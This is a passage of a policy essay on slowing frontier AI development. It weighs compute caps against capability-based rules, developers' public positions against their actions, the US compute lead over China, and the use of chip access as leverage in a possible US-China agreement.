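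Limits on compute are more contentious. Lifland favors capping the compute that developers use for AI research, and says Amodei prefers to block models that reach dangerous capability levels without matching improvements in safety. A cap on research compute would restrict most of what Anthropic was paying for in 2025, whereas a capability rule would take effect only when a model failed to meet the standard.

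*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Yet OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors to the main network opposing strict regulation. Developers' statements are therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to a specific bill. Anthropic's actions are better evidence, but they show only that it accepts short delays and outside scrutiny, which leave its revenue largely intact. No leading developer has volunteered to leave chips idle or stop buying them.

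### American dominance and a deal with China

In the November essay, Amodei still describes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but no longer cites the financial interests opposed to one. Amodei now argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build AI, that AI will bring benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Gage explains that Leading the Future's backers also argue that regulation would help China.

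The gap in compute suggests the United States has some room to slow down. At the end of 2025, the five American hyperscalers owned about 14 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies. If China's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent world rate, it would reach the five companies' end-of-2025 level in a little over two years. The gap between models is much smaller. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, probably because Chinese developers can rent chips abroad and learn from methods that others have already tested. The United States might keep its lead through a unilateral pause of a few months, but would lose it in a pause of several years.

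Some economists doubt that the lead is worth so much. In *Who'll win AI race?*, Sweet (2026) reports that Furman thinks that being first will matter only in some areas and that both countries share the risk of AI going rogue. If he is right, the United States would give up less by signing an agreement than supporters of the race assume.

American dominance could also provide leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue in their Carnegie study that even a minor host country can gain influence by threatening to take its data centers offline. If so, the United States should have a great deal of influence. It could offer China chips or access to data centers in return for inspections, and threaten tighter restrictions if China refused. A threat to switch off its own compute would be less credible, because American companies would lose so much revenue. For the same reason, an American pause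 would be a convincing sign that Washington was serious.

Lifland and the AI Futures Project recommend that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown such as Plan A. The project thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably cannot solve the problem alone. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

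Dominance also gives Washington reason to refuse a limit, since a government that expects to win gains little from a treaty that lets its rival catch up. Amodei's plan calls for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". The two are hard to combine because the controls help preserve the lead that would allow the United States to pause, but chips are also probably the most valuable thing it could offer China.

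Ordinary chip exports give up this leverage without getting an agreement in return. If Nvidia sells China millions of advanced chips, the United States earns revenue but gets no right to check where the chips go or how they are used. Democrats in Congress have opened an investigation into the Commerce Department's approval of such sales, and the law firm WilmerHale expects more scrutiny next year.

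The US hardware lead is unlikely to disappear soon, so Washington could postpone a deal for several years and still have far more compute than China. But better algorithms would meanwhile weaken any agreement based on counting chips.

The United States and China have so far agreed on much less than a limit. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps. A hotline does not require either country to disclose its data centers or shut down chips, but officials who use it to discuss accidents would at least know whom to contact about a slowdown.
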